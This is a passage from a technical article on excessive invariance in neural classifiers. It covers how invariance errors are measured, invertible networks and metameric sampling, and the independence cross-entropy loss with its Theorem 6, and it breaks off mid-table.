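# Training objectives that penalize excessive invariance in classifiers

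## Excessive invariance and how it is measured

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer after a change that should alter it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a "3" from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. People read the result as a "5", but excessively invariant classifiers still label it "3".

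Excessive invariance is a classifier's tendency to keep the same output when the input has changed enough to deserve another label. It is the opposite of a better-known fault, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the prediction. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several training methods to reduce excessive invariance. Whether those methods work depends on how one measures the fault, which is difficult to do well.

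### Two kinds of error

Treat an input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers (784 brightness values for an MNIST image) and let there be $C$ classes. A neural network $F$ computes one score per class, $F_1(x),\dots,F_C(x)$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the classifier $f$ predicts the class with the highest one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{F_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{F_j(x)}},\qquad f(x)=\arg\max_k\, p_k(x).$$

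Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y(x)$ for an example $x$ with correct label $y$, averaged over the training set. The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, not on which parts of the input produced it. Once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, learning the others barely reduces the loss. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as a major reason for excessive invariance.

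Judging a prediction on an edited input requires an oracle $O$, meaning a source of the true label for any input. In practice the oracle is usually a panel of people. Tramèr and colleagues also let it return $\bot$ for an input that shows no class at all. Now take an input $x$ that the classifier gets right and an edited version $x^*$. A sensitivity error occurs when

$$O(x^*)=O(x)\quad\text{but}\quad f(x^*)\neq f(x),$$

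and an invariance error when

$$f(x^*)=f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad O(x^*)\neq O(x)\ \text{ and }\ O(x^*)\neq\bot.$$

Both definitions normally limit the size of the edit, $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation bound. The choice of norm determines which edits count as small. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, $\ell_\infty$ takes the largest change to any one pixel (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), and $\ell_2$ is Euclidean length. Without a bound, an invariance error would be trivial to produce. Given an "8", any unmodified image of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an "8" would qualify. Jacobsen and colleagues left the edit unbounded in 2018, but they could require more than an unchanged prediction, because their definition also covers inputs that share all their logits or all the activations of a hidden layer.

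Although the formulas define the two errors separately, Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be either one, depending on the reference point. Suppose a classifier labels an image of a "5" as a "3". The image is an invariance error if it was made by editing a "3", and a sensitivity error if it was made by editing a "5" that the classifier labels correctly.

The literature has no settled names for these two kinds of error. Jacobsen's group distinguishes "perturbation-based" from "invariance-based" adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a model fail. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, a paper on text, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call sensitivity errors "fickle" and invariance errors "obstinate". They note that other authors prefer "over-sensitive" and "over-stable".

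### Why test accuracy does not reveal the fault

Excessive invariance can be defined exactly in a toy problem from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew random points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii $R_1=1$ and $R_2=1.3$. The task is to tell which sphere a point came from. The oracle depends only on the vector's length, and the ideal classifier compares that length with the midpoint, 1.15.

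Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that does the same thing but never looks at the last coordinate:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\sqrt{x_1^2+\dots+x_{d-1}^2}-\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}\right).$$

The classifier is perfect on random samples. Dropping a coordinate can only shorten a vector, so the norm of an inner point always stays below 1.15. The norm of an outer point falls below 1.15 only if its last coordinate exceeds about 0.61 in absolute value. A single coordinate of a random point on the outer sphere has a standard deviation of about $1.3/\sqrt{500}\approx0.06$, so an error requires a deviation of more than ten standard deviations, which would not occur in any test set that could be collected.

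Raising the last coordinate of any inner point to roughly 0.83, while holding the first 499 fixed, increases the vector's length to 1.3. The point now lies on the outer sphere, so its true label has changed, but the quantity that the classifier computes has not. Doing this to every inner point reduces accuracy to chance, because all the data now lie on the outer sphere and the classifier still labels half of them "inner".

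Ignoring coordinates also produces sensitivity errors, though on other points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this for a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. The attack starts from a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until it predicts "inner", and stretches the ignored ones to keep the point on the outer sphere. The prediction changes even though the true label does not. This attack, which keeps every point on one of the two spheres, cannot succeed from the inner sphere, just as the invariance attack cannot succeed from the outer one. Someone who tested only for sensitivity errors, on data mostly from the inner sphere, would have judged the classifier sound.

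Training can produce a classifier much like one that skips coordinates, even when nobody intends it to. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions a classifier can ignore 62% of the input and still have an error rate of about $10^{-14}$. They then trained a network with half the hidden units that a perfect solution needs, and estimated its error rates at $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer.

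Clean accuracy, which is measured on an unmodified test set, cannot reveal excessive invariance when the test set comes from the same distribution as the training set. Both sets lack the inputs on which the ignored information would decide the label. Real data also lack such inputs. In MNIST, for instance, Tramèr and colleagues observe that the number of bright pixels predicts the class "8" fairly well, though people would not define an "8" that way.

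### Why reducing one error can raise the other

A classifier that assigns every input the same label never makes a sensitivity error, but it is vulnerable to every possible invariance attack. Jacobsen and colleagues used this degenerate case in 2019 to argue that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance should be monitored together.

The usual defence against sensitivity errors pushes some way in that direction. Adversarial training searches, for each training image, for the edit within $\varepsilon$ that most damages the prediction, and then trains the network to give the original label anyway. The search method is commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps uphill on the loss and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one. The quantity that such training tries to lower is the robust error,

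$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big).$$

Every point inside the bound counts as having label $y$, whether or not a person would agree, because this formula does not include the oracle.

That would do no harm if inputs with the same label always lay closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle when, for any $x$, any $x_1$ with the same label and any $x_2$ with a different one, $\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$. Distance-oracle misalignment is the failure of this condition, and pixel norms are badly misaligned. In a photograph of a goldfinch, an edit of $\ell_2$ size 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

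No single $\varepsilon$ prevents both sensitivity errors and excessive invariance. Let $x_2$ be the nearest input to $x$ with a different label, at distance $\varepsilon^*$, and let $x_1$ be an input with the same label as $x$ that lies farther away. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, training does not constrain the classifier's output at $x_1$, and the classifier may make a sensitivity error there. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover $x_1$, it also covers $x_2$, and training then pushes the classifier to give $x_2$ the label of $x$, which is wrong. The distance $\varepsilon^*$ also varies from image to image, so a bound that is safe for one digit is too wide for another.

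Finding an aligned distance, which would avoid this problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new input correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

The argument shows that the conflict exists but not how large it is. It gives no reason to expect harm from a bound well below $\varepsilon^*$, where training never demands a wrong label. Yet Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST models trained with $\ell_\infty$ bounds below 0.1 already made more invariance errors than undefended ones, so the geometry cannot be the only cause. Their experiments suggest that the invariance extends to perturbations larger than the training bound, while robustness to sensitivity attacks hardly does.

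### The human-labelled MNIST set

Counting invariance errors directly requires images whose true label has changed and people to confirm the change. Tramèr and colleagues built such a set from 100 random MNIST test images. For each image, their program applies small rotations, shifts, shears and resizings to the training digits of other classes and picks the result nearest to the image in pixel space. The $\ell_0$ version then groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every subset of clusters, and uses a generative model to pick a convincing result with few changes. The median successful edit altered 25 pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ version blends the image towards the chosen digit without changing any pixel's value by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One author also edited 50 images by hand.

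Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unedited. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of raters agreed on a label other than the original. In the published table, 55 of the 100 $\ell_0$ edits succeeded, along with 21 of the $\ell_\infty$ edits at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Hand edits at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time. The figure of 55 is somewhat doubtful, because the text of the 2019 version gives 48 under the same rule. Unlike 55, 48 adds up to 100 with the 34 images that kept their label and the 18 on which raters reached no consensus.

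An undefended network matched the new human label on 80% of the successful $\ell_0$ edits. A network adversarially trained with PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.3 matched it on 56%, and one trained under an $\ell_2$ bound of 2 on only 27%. These edits exceed the bounds used to train the two defended networks, so the errors don't show that either network failed within its bound. The $\ell_\infty$ edits of size 0.3 allow a stricter comparison because they stay within the first defended network's bound. The undefended network matched the human label on 33% of these edits and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network on none, though this result is based on about 21 images.

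The defended networks seem much worse or only slightly worse depending heavily on the baseline. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues used a different undefended network, which scored 54% on the $\ell_0$ edits and 0% on the $\ell_\infty$ edits, no better than the $\ell_\infty$-trained model. Firmer evidence comes from a 2020 series of networks with the same architecture, adversarially trained at bounds from 0 to 0.4. Their agreement with people fell as the bound rose.

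Agreement with human labels is the measure closest to the definition of an invariance error, but it has limitations. It counts any answer other than the new label as a failure, even if that answer also differs from the old label. The edits do not target a particular model, so they provide little evidence about any one model's worst case. Each image takes minutes to compute, and a panel of people must then label it. The search also makes sense only where pixel-by-pixel comparison does, which is why the set consists of MNIST digits and not photographs.

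### Other yardsticks

Excessive invariance takes less work to measure in text when no person has to check each label. Chen and colleagues replace one word of a sentence with its antonym and record the attack success rate, here the share of attacked inputs on which the model keeps its original answer. This measure assumes that the swap changes the correct label, which is not always true. For example, if "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" becomes "the weather is bad, …", the sentence still implies that we should have some outdoor activities. They therefore used only two tasks on pairs of sentences, and only the classes in those tasks where an antonym is likely to change the label.

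A test set with a shortcut removed needs no new labels either. The experimenter adds an easy clue to the class in the training images and leaves it out at test time, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with shiftMNIST, a version of MNIST. A high error rate then indicates that the network made little use of the digit itself. This evidence of excessive invariance is indirect, because a prediction that changes between an image with the clue and the same image without it, while the true label stays the same, is a sensitivity error. The test also covers only the clue that the experimenter added.

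Metamers probe a network without a planted clue or a chosen edit. A metamer is an input that looks different from another but produces the same activations in a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start from white noise and adjust it by gradient descent until its activations match those of a natural image. They then ask people to assign the result to one of 16 categories. For all ten standard vision models that they tested, recognition fell to near chance at the latest layers. (An invertible network, which can run backwards from activations to input, yields metamers exactly and without the search.)

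Most of these late-layer metamers look like noise. The oracle would label them $\bot$, so they are not invariance errors by the definition above. They show that the network accepts inputs that depict no object, a related but different fault from mistaking a "5" for a "3". Part of this fault seems specific to each network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but obtained recognisable ones by matching several convolutional networks at once. They scored recognisability with other classifiers and image-quality measures instead of human raters. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to another family of models, repeats the 2023 finding that no training method fully closed the gap with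 people.

The newest measure estimates how large a region of input space a network assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collect images to which a network gives more than 90% probability for a class, again by gradient steps from random noise. They estimate the dimension of the collection by the participation ratio, $(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2/\sum_j\lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the estimated dimension was about 3,060. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural images of a class. Because the gradient steps start from noise and stop at the first image above 90%, the estimate describes the part of the region nearest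 to noise. Most of the samples, like most late-layer metamers, are unrecognizable to people.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same training method. Adversarial training lowered models' agreement with people on the edited digits, but it made metamers easier to recognise and is associated with smaller class regions. Tramèr and colleagues consider their result on edited digits compatible with earlier findings of this sort, because theirs concerns the final decision under small edits, while the others concern hidden layers or logits under unlimited edits. Across 25 adversarially trained vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to sensitivity attacks and metamer recognisability, so the first cannot be used as a measure of the second.

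## Invertible networks and the information a classifier ignores

A classifier may miss a change of class because its layers have destroyed the information that would reveal it, or because its final decision ignores that information even though the layers have kept it. Invertible networks help to separate these explanations. Their exact input can be recovered from their output, so their layers lose no information, and any invariance error they make involves information they have kept.

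### How ordinary layers lose information

A typical layer computes $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b)$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose we know $y$ and want to recover $x$. Each positive output gives one equation, but a zero gives only an inequality, because any negative number would have produced it. Recovering $x$ exactly therefore normally requires at least as many positive outputs as $x$ has values.

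Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, derived this condition and showed that a trained layer can fail it badly. The first layer of their MNIST network had 100 units, which give at most 100 equations for 784 unknown pixels. They changed a "3" into a "6" and into a "4" without changing any of the 100 outputs, so no later layer could separate the three images. In a wider layer of 3,500 units, the outputs determined the input for some test images but not for others.

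Image classifiers also lose information when they shrink the picture, for instance by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values. Many researchers thought such losses were necessary, because a classifier has to ignore position, lighting and many other things that do not affect the class.

### Coupling layers

Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, introduced a layer that loses nothing. It splits its input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses the first to shift the second:

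$$y_1=x_1,\quad y_2=x_2+m(x_1)\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad x_1=y_1,\quad x_2=y_2-m(y_1).$$

This is an additive coupling layer. The function $m$ can be any neural network, even a non-invertible one with ReLUs, because the layer's inverse computes $m$ again from the unchanged part and subtracts the result.

The first layer adds $m(a)=a^2$ to the second number of an input $(a,b)$, so $(2,5)$ becomes $(2,\,5+4)=(2,9)$. A second layer adds $k(b)=\max(0,b-6)$ to the first number, which gives $(2+3,\,9)=(5,9)$. Subtracting $k(9)=3$ from 5 recovers 2, and subtracting $m(2)=4$ from 9 then recovers 5. Neither function is invertible (squaring, for example, turns both 2 and −2 into 4), but the two layers together still map $(2,5)$ and $(-2,5)$ to different outputs, $(5,9)$ and $(1,9)$.

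The parts have to swap roles because each layer leaves one of them unchanged. When each part holds many numbers, it takes at least three layers before every number can influence every other.

### From RevNet to a fully invertible classifier

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, built image classifiers largely from coupling layers to save memory. These RevNets still contained a few lossy steps that shrank the image. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, replaced those steps with a reshuffling that moves each 2 × 2 block of values into four separate channels, which shrinks the image without discarding any values. The network loses information only in its last stage, which averages over positions, applies a ReLU and maps the result linearly to the class scores.

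On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an i-RevNet with 29 million parameters had a top-1 error (the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong) of 26.7%, against 25.2% for a RevNet of similar size. A second version, which padded the data with zeros to make its layers wider, had an error of 24.7%. This equaled the error of a standard 50-layer ResNet, but the i-RevNet had 181 million parameters and the ResNet had 26 million. A classifier can therefore reach ordinary accuracy without discarding any information about the input before its last stage.

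That last stage prevents anyone from choosing a set of logits and working back to a unique image. Later in 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues removed the final linear layer for their study of excessive invariance. Their fully invertible RevNet, $F$, turns an image of $d$ values into $d$ outputs, $z=F(x)$, and $C$ of these serve directly as the logits:

$$z_s=(z_1,\dots,z_C),\qquad z_n=(z_{C+1},\dots,z_d).$$

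They call $z_s$ the semantic variables and $z_n$ the nuisance variables. These names describe how the classifier uses the coordinates, and $z_n$ may still contain information about the class. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with 1,000 classes the classifier ignores more than 99% of the outputs.

The simplified network's errors on the ImageNet validation set were within the range of well-known classifiers, though well behind the 50-layer ResNet:

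| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully invertible RevNet | 29.50% | 11.30% |
| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| ResNet18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| ResNet50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |
| i-RevNet, 300 layers | 26.70% | not given |

### Metameric sampling

With such a network, finding inputs that share all their logits takes no search. Run image A forward and keep its logits, $z_s^A$. Run image B forward and keep its nuisance variables, $z_n^B$. Then join the two and run the network backwards:

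$$x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}(z_s^A,\,z_n^B).$$

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, so the classifier assigns it the same probability for every class. Jacobsen and colleagues call this metameric sampling. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the result looked like B. They could combine the content of practically any image with the logits of any other.

The evidence is a set of images, some with coloured artefacts, that no panel of people labelled. Their content is still much easier to see than in the noise-like metamers of Feather and colleagues, because $z_n^B$ comes from a real photograph. The metamer search starts from white noise, and nothing in that search favours adding a recognisable object. The method is nevertheless a heuristic, since it would produce true samples from the data distribution only if $z_s$ and $z_n$ were statistically independent.

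To check that the fault was not limited to invertible networks, the group attacked an ordinary 152-layer ResNet by gradient descent. They adjusted the pixels of image B for 3,000 steps to minimise the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of image A, with no limit on the size of the change. The resulting images again showed one thing while their logits nearly matched those of another. The attack needed thousands of gradient steps to reach an approximate match, whereas an invertible network gives an exact one in a single backward run.

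A later method, described in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023), follows a whole path of such images. It starts from A and moves towards B, but at each step it removes the part of the movement along the gradient of the loss. The remaining movement hardly changes the classifier's confidence, and a small correction makes up for any drop. In one example, a goose gradually becomes a Scottish terrier while a ResNet-50 still classifies the image as a goose with high confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the first image and the last. The method needs only gradients, so it also works on vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers.

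Here too, whether such an image counts as an invariance error or a sensitivity error depends on whether one compares it with A or with B. In the 2023 experiments, for example, the classifier was insensitive along the straight lines but very sensitive at the end, where confidence in "goose" collapsed as soon as the line went slightly past its end point. To learn whether the classifier ignores useful information, one has to look at what $z_n$ contains.

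### Information that is kept but not used

Jacobsen and colleagues trained their network on MNIST with plain cross-entropy and then trained a separate classifier on $z_n$ alone. The test error was 0.39% for the logits and 0.34% for the separate classifier. This difference is only about five images in a test set of 10,000, so the supposed nuisance variables $z_n$ identify the digit as well as the logits do.

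Mutual information, written $I$, helps to explain how this happens. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because an invertible network loses nothing, the information that an image carries about its label $y$ divides exactly into two terms:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

The second term is the information about the label that $z_n$ adds once the logits are known. Invertibility fixes the sum of the two terms, so the second shrinks as cross-entropy training raises the first, and it is close to zero once the logits predict the training labels. But the label can still be predicted from $z_n$ alone, through features of the digit that the logits do not reflect. Changing only those features produces invariance errors.

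In the version of shiftMNIST where a single pixel is planted as a clue, the fully invertible RevNet classified every training image correctly but got 57% of the test images wrong once the pixel was removed. An ordinary ResNet got 74% wrong. The RevNet still relied heavily on the pixel, even though its output kept all the information about the digit. Jacobsen and colleagues responded with a training loss that removes label information from $z_n$.

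More recent work suggests that language models commonly keep the information in their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard decoder-only transformers, the usual design for text generators, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. They also compared billions of pairs of states across six models and found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than $10^{-6}$ apart. The proof relies on text being discrete and on smooth activation functions, so it does not carry over to images or ReLU layers. It also does not require the states to differ by much, so a model can satisfy the theorem and still give the same answer to two sentences with opposite meanings.

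### Cost, fixed dimension and unstable inverses

Reversible networks use less memory but more computation. Training normally stores every layer's activations until the backward pass, so memory use grows with depth. A RevNet instead recomputes them from the layer above. Gomez and colleagues put the extra computation at about 33% in theory and nearer 50% on graphics processors. Their RevNet had an ImageNet error of 23.10%, against 23.01% for a comparable ResNet. Making the remaining steps invertible, as i-RevNets do, increased the run time by a third over plain RevNets.

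The fixed dimension is a harder limit, because most classifiers benefit from wide layers, but a network that matches inputs and outputs one to one must keep the same number of values throughout. Padding with zeros allows wider layers, as in the larger i-RevNet, but the padded network can reach only some of the points in its output space. In metameric sampling, a mixture of A's logits and B's nuisances may therefore correspond to no image.

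Invertible networks also face a geometric restriction. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) explains that those of fixed dimension can stretch and bend the input space but cannot unlink two linked classes, however many layers they have. Concentric classes pose a similar problem, which affects another experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues. They trained a fully invertible RevNet on concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It classified every sample correctly, but metameric sampling found a path from the inner sphere to the outer one along which the prediction never changed. A classifier trained on $z_n$ did not have this failure.

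"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes the failure to excessive invariance, but the architecture guarantees some error. The boundary between two logits is a flat surface in the output space. If the invertible network sent the whole outer sphere to one side of it, everything inside that sphere, including the inner sphere, would land on the same side. Some points must therefore get the wrong label whatever loss the network is trained with. The classifier on $z_n$ was an ordinary ReLU network without this limitation, so the comparison overstates the role of cross-entropy. The MNIST result does not depend on this argument.

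Finally, a network that is invertible in exact arithmetic can fail to be invertible on a computer because of rounding. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, traced much of this problem to affine coupling layers. These layers, a variant from *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016), multiply $x_2$ by a scale before shifting it, so the inverse must divide by that scale. In their toy example, each layer multiplies the second number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After about eight layers, the original number's contribution to the result is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, and each step of the inverse then multiplies that error by ten.

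The same thing happened in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10:

| Coupling and added penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Additive, none | 89.73% | 0.043 |
| Affine, none | 89.07% | infinite |
| Affine, penalty on stretching in either direction | 89.47% | 0.00096 |

The failure of the inverse was almost undetectable from accuracy. The penalty restored the inverse and made training take 1.26 times as long. It acts only near the training data, which is enough for saving memory but perhaps not for metameric sampling, where the mixed outputs may be far from any the network produced in training. The ImageNet model of Jacobsen and colleagues used additive layers in its first three stages and affine layers in the last. Running each metamer through the network again and comparing its logits with A's would reveal a bad inverse.

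Additive layers are safer, but they can still compress information heavily. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon recovered ImageNet images from an i-RevNet with a relative error of $3\times10^{-6}$. Yet around a typical image, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the network's response (measured by squared singular values). Changes in most other directions had only a small effect on the output. An invertible network can therefore be almost as invariant in practice as one that discards information.

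Later work has mostly aimed to save memory. *Reversible Vision Transformers* (2023) reports using 15.5 times less memory per image on a large model, and *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the idea to language models, including existing ones converted after training. Rounding error remains a problem in deep networks. *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures* (2024) removes it by rounding activations to a fixed grid and storing a little extra information, while *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) reduces it by doing the critical additions in 64-bit arithmetic. Invertible residual networks limit how strongly each layer's correction can vary instead of splitting the input. According to *VINA* (2026), this allows more flexible designs than coupling layers do, but makes the inverse slower to compute.

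## The independence cross-entropy loss

After cross-entropy training, the nuisance variables $z_n$ of Jacobsen and colleagues' fully invertible RevNet still contained label information that its predictions never used. Their 2018 paper also proposed the independence cross-entropy loss, which drives this information out of $z_n$ during training. Because the network is invertible, the information should end up in the logits, where it can affect the prediction. The paper supports the loss with a theorem that guarantees less than it seems to and with encouraging but small experiments on MNIST.

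### Counting label information in two orders

The entropy of a label $y$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the input:

$$H(y)=-\sum_{k=1}^{C}p(y=k)\log_2 p(y=k).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A digit that is equally likely to be any of ten has $\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits, and the MNIST labels come very close to that. The conditional entropy $H(y\mid z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $z$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and its conditional form measures what one variable adds for someone who already knows another:

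$$I(y;z)=H(y)-H(y\mid z),\qquad I(y;z_n\mid z_s)=H(y\mid z_s)-H(y\mid z_s,z_n).$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when $y$ and $z$ are independent, and it equals $H(y)$ when $z$ determines the label. The earlier split of $I(y;x)$ began with the logits, but the chain rule also allows the opposite order:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

The smallest example has two input bits. Let the label $y$ be a fair coin, and let every training input carry two copies of it, $a$ and $b$, so that $a=b=y$. Here $a$ is an accidental clue and $b$ is the feature that people go by. A network that puts $a$ in the logits and $b$ in the nuisance variables $z_n$ predicts every training label correctly. If the logits are counted first, they supply the whole bit and $z_n$ adds nothing. Cross-entropy is then at its minimum and provides no training signal to change the network. But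 if $z_n$ is counted first, it supplies the whole bit and the logits add nothing. The network never uses this second copy of the label, so editing $b$ alone produces an invariance error.

The second order suggests another training target, which is to lower $I(y;z_n)$ to zero. Because the total is fixed at 1 bit, this forces $I(y;z_s\mid z_n)$ up to 1. The intended solution moves $b$ into the logits next to $a$ and leaves only information unrelated to the label in $z_n$.

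### The terms of the loss

To lower $I(y;z_n)$, one first has to estimate it. Jacobsen and colleagues add a second network for this, the nuisance classifier, which receives only $z_n$ and gives each class a probability $q_\phi(y\mid z_n)$. Here $\phi$ stands for its weights and $\theta$ for those of the invertible network. With $p_y(x)$ as the probability that the logits give to the correct label, the loss is

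$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)+\log q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the logits. The second is the log-probability that the nuisance classifier gives to the correct label. Updates to $\phi$ raise this log-probability, so the nuisance classifier gets better at predicting the label from $z_n$. Updates to $\theta$ lower it, so the invertible network rearranges its outputs until the nuisance classifier can no longer do this.

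The connection to mutual information is a standard bound. No classifier's average log-loss can fall below the conditional entropy $H(y\mid z_n)$, and therefore

$$I(y;z_n)\ \ge\ H(y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(y\mid z_n)\big].$$

Because $H(y)$ is constant for a given data set, the second term of the loss equals this lower bound up to a constant. Training the nuisance classifier tightens the bound, and training the invertible network lowers it. If $z_n$ becomes independent of the label, the nuisance classifier can do no better than output the class frequencies, which are about 10% for each digit on MNIST, whatever the image.

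The adversarial training works only if the nuisance classifier is updated well enough to track changes in the invertible network. Otherwise, the network can lower the second term without limit by making the classifier assign ever lower probability to the correct label. This doesn't remove label information from $z_n$, because a classifier that consistently avoids the correct label still depends on that information. A later method by Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, uses similar adversarial training but, to avoid possible instability, trains the main network to bring the nuisance classifier's output close to equal probabilities for all classes.

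Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term, for stability and to help separate $z_s$ from $z_n$:

$$-\sum_{k}\log p_k(z_{n,k})-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F_\theta(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Each $p_k$ is a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance shared by all classes. The sum is small when each nuisance variable takes typical values under its $p_k$, so clusters in $z_n$ that differ from digit to digit raise the loss. The determinant measures how much the network stretches volume around $x$. Without it, the network could make the sum small just by squeezing all nuisance values close together.

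Unlike most remedies for excessive invariance, the method needs no edited images or new labels. However, it requires an invertible architecture, a second network to train, and min-max optimisation instead of plain minimisation.

### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Jacobsen and colleagues describe an attack as a shift from the training distribution to an adversarial one. Their Theorem 6 has three premises:

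$$I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)=0,$$
$$I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_n)\le I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n),$$
$$I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s).$$

In words, the premises are that training has removed all label information from the nuisance variables, that the shift does not put any back, and that knowing $z_n$ never makes the logits more informative about the label. The last premise rules out synergy, where two variables together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

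The proof is short. Apply the chain rule under the shifted distribution, then use the premises:

$$I_{\text{adv}}(y;x)=I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_n)+I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s\mid z_n)\le 0+I_{\text{adv}}(y;z_s).$$

The network computes the logits from $x$, so they cannot contain more label information than $x$ does. The two sides must be equal, so the logits contain all the label information that remains after the shift.

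The printed theorem equates the information in the shifted logits with $I_{\text{train}}(y;x)$, the label information in the training inputs, but the proof in the appendix arrives at $I_{\text{adv}}(y;x)$, the label information in the shifted inputs. The proof's version is the defensible one, because if a shift blanked out every image, no logits could recover the label information in the training images. The printed version also requires the assumption that the shift leaves the total label information unchanged, which Jeong and colleagues state in the corresponding lemma of their paper. The slip is harmless for attacks that leave a readable digit in the image.

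The premises themselves are a bigger problem.

### Does training empty the nuisance variables?

The first premise requires $I_{\text{train}}(y;z_n)$ to be zero, but training minimises only a lower bound on it. A low value of the bound can mean either that $z_n$ holds no label information or that this nuisance classifier did not find it.

Researchers who use the same kind of adversarial training to hide personal attributes have repeatedly encountered this problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), a network learned to predict the sentiment of a text while an adversary was trained to predict race from the network's internal representation. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, then reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens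 of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same result for its models and attributes such leaks to adversaries of limited capacity and to attributes that correlate with the prediction target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) adds a theoretical case in which an encoder that keeps the unwanted feature gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as one that removes it, and also does better on the main task.

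Those settings are harder in one respect, because a single representation has to support the main task while hiding the attribute, whereas the nuisance variables don't have to support any task. But in either setting, a finite adversary can fail to detect remaining information.

On MNIST there is no need to guess, because Jacobsen and colleagues repeated their test of $z_n$ with the new loss:

| Loss | Error from the logits | Error from $z_n$ alone |
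|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 0.39% | 0.34% |
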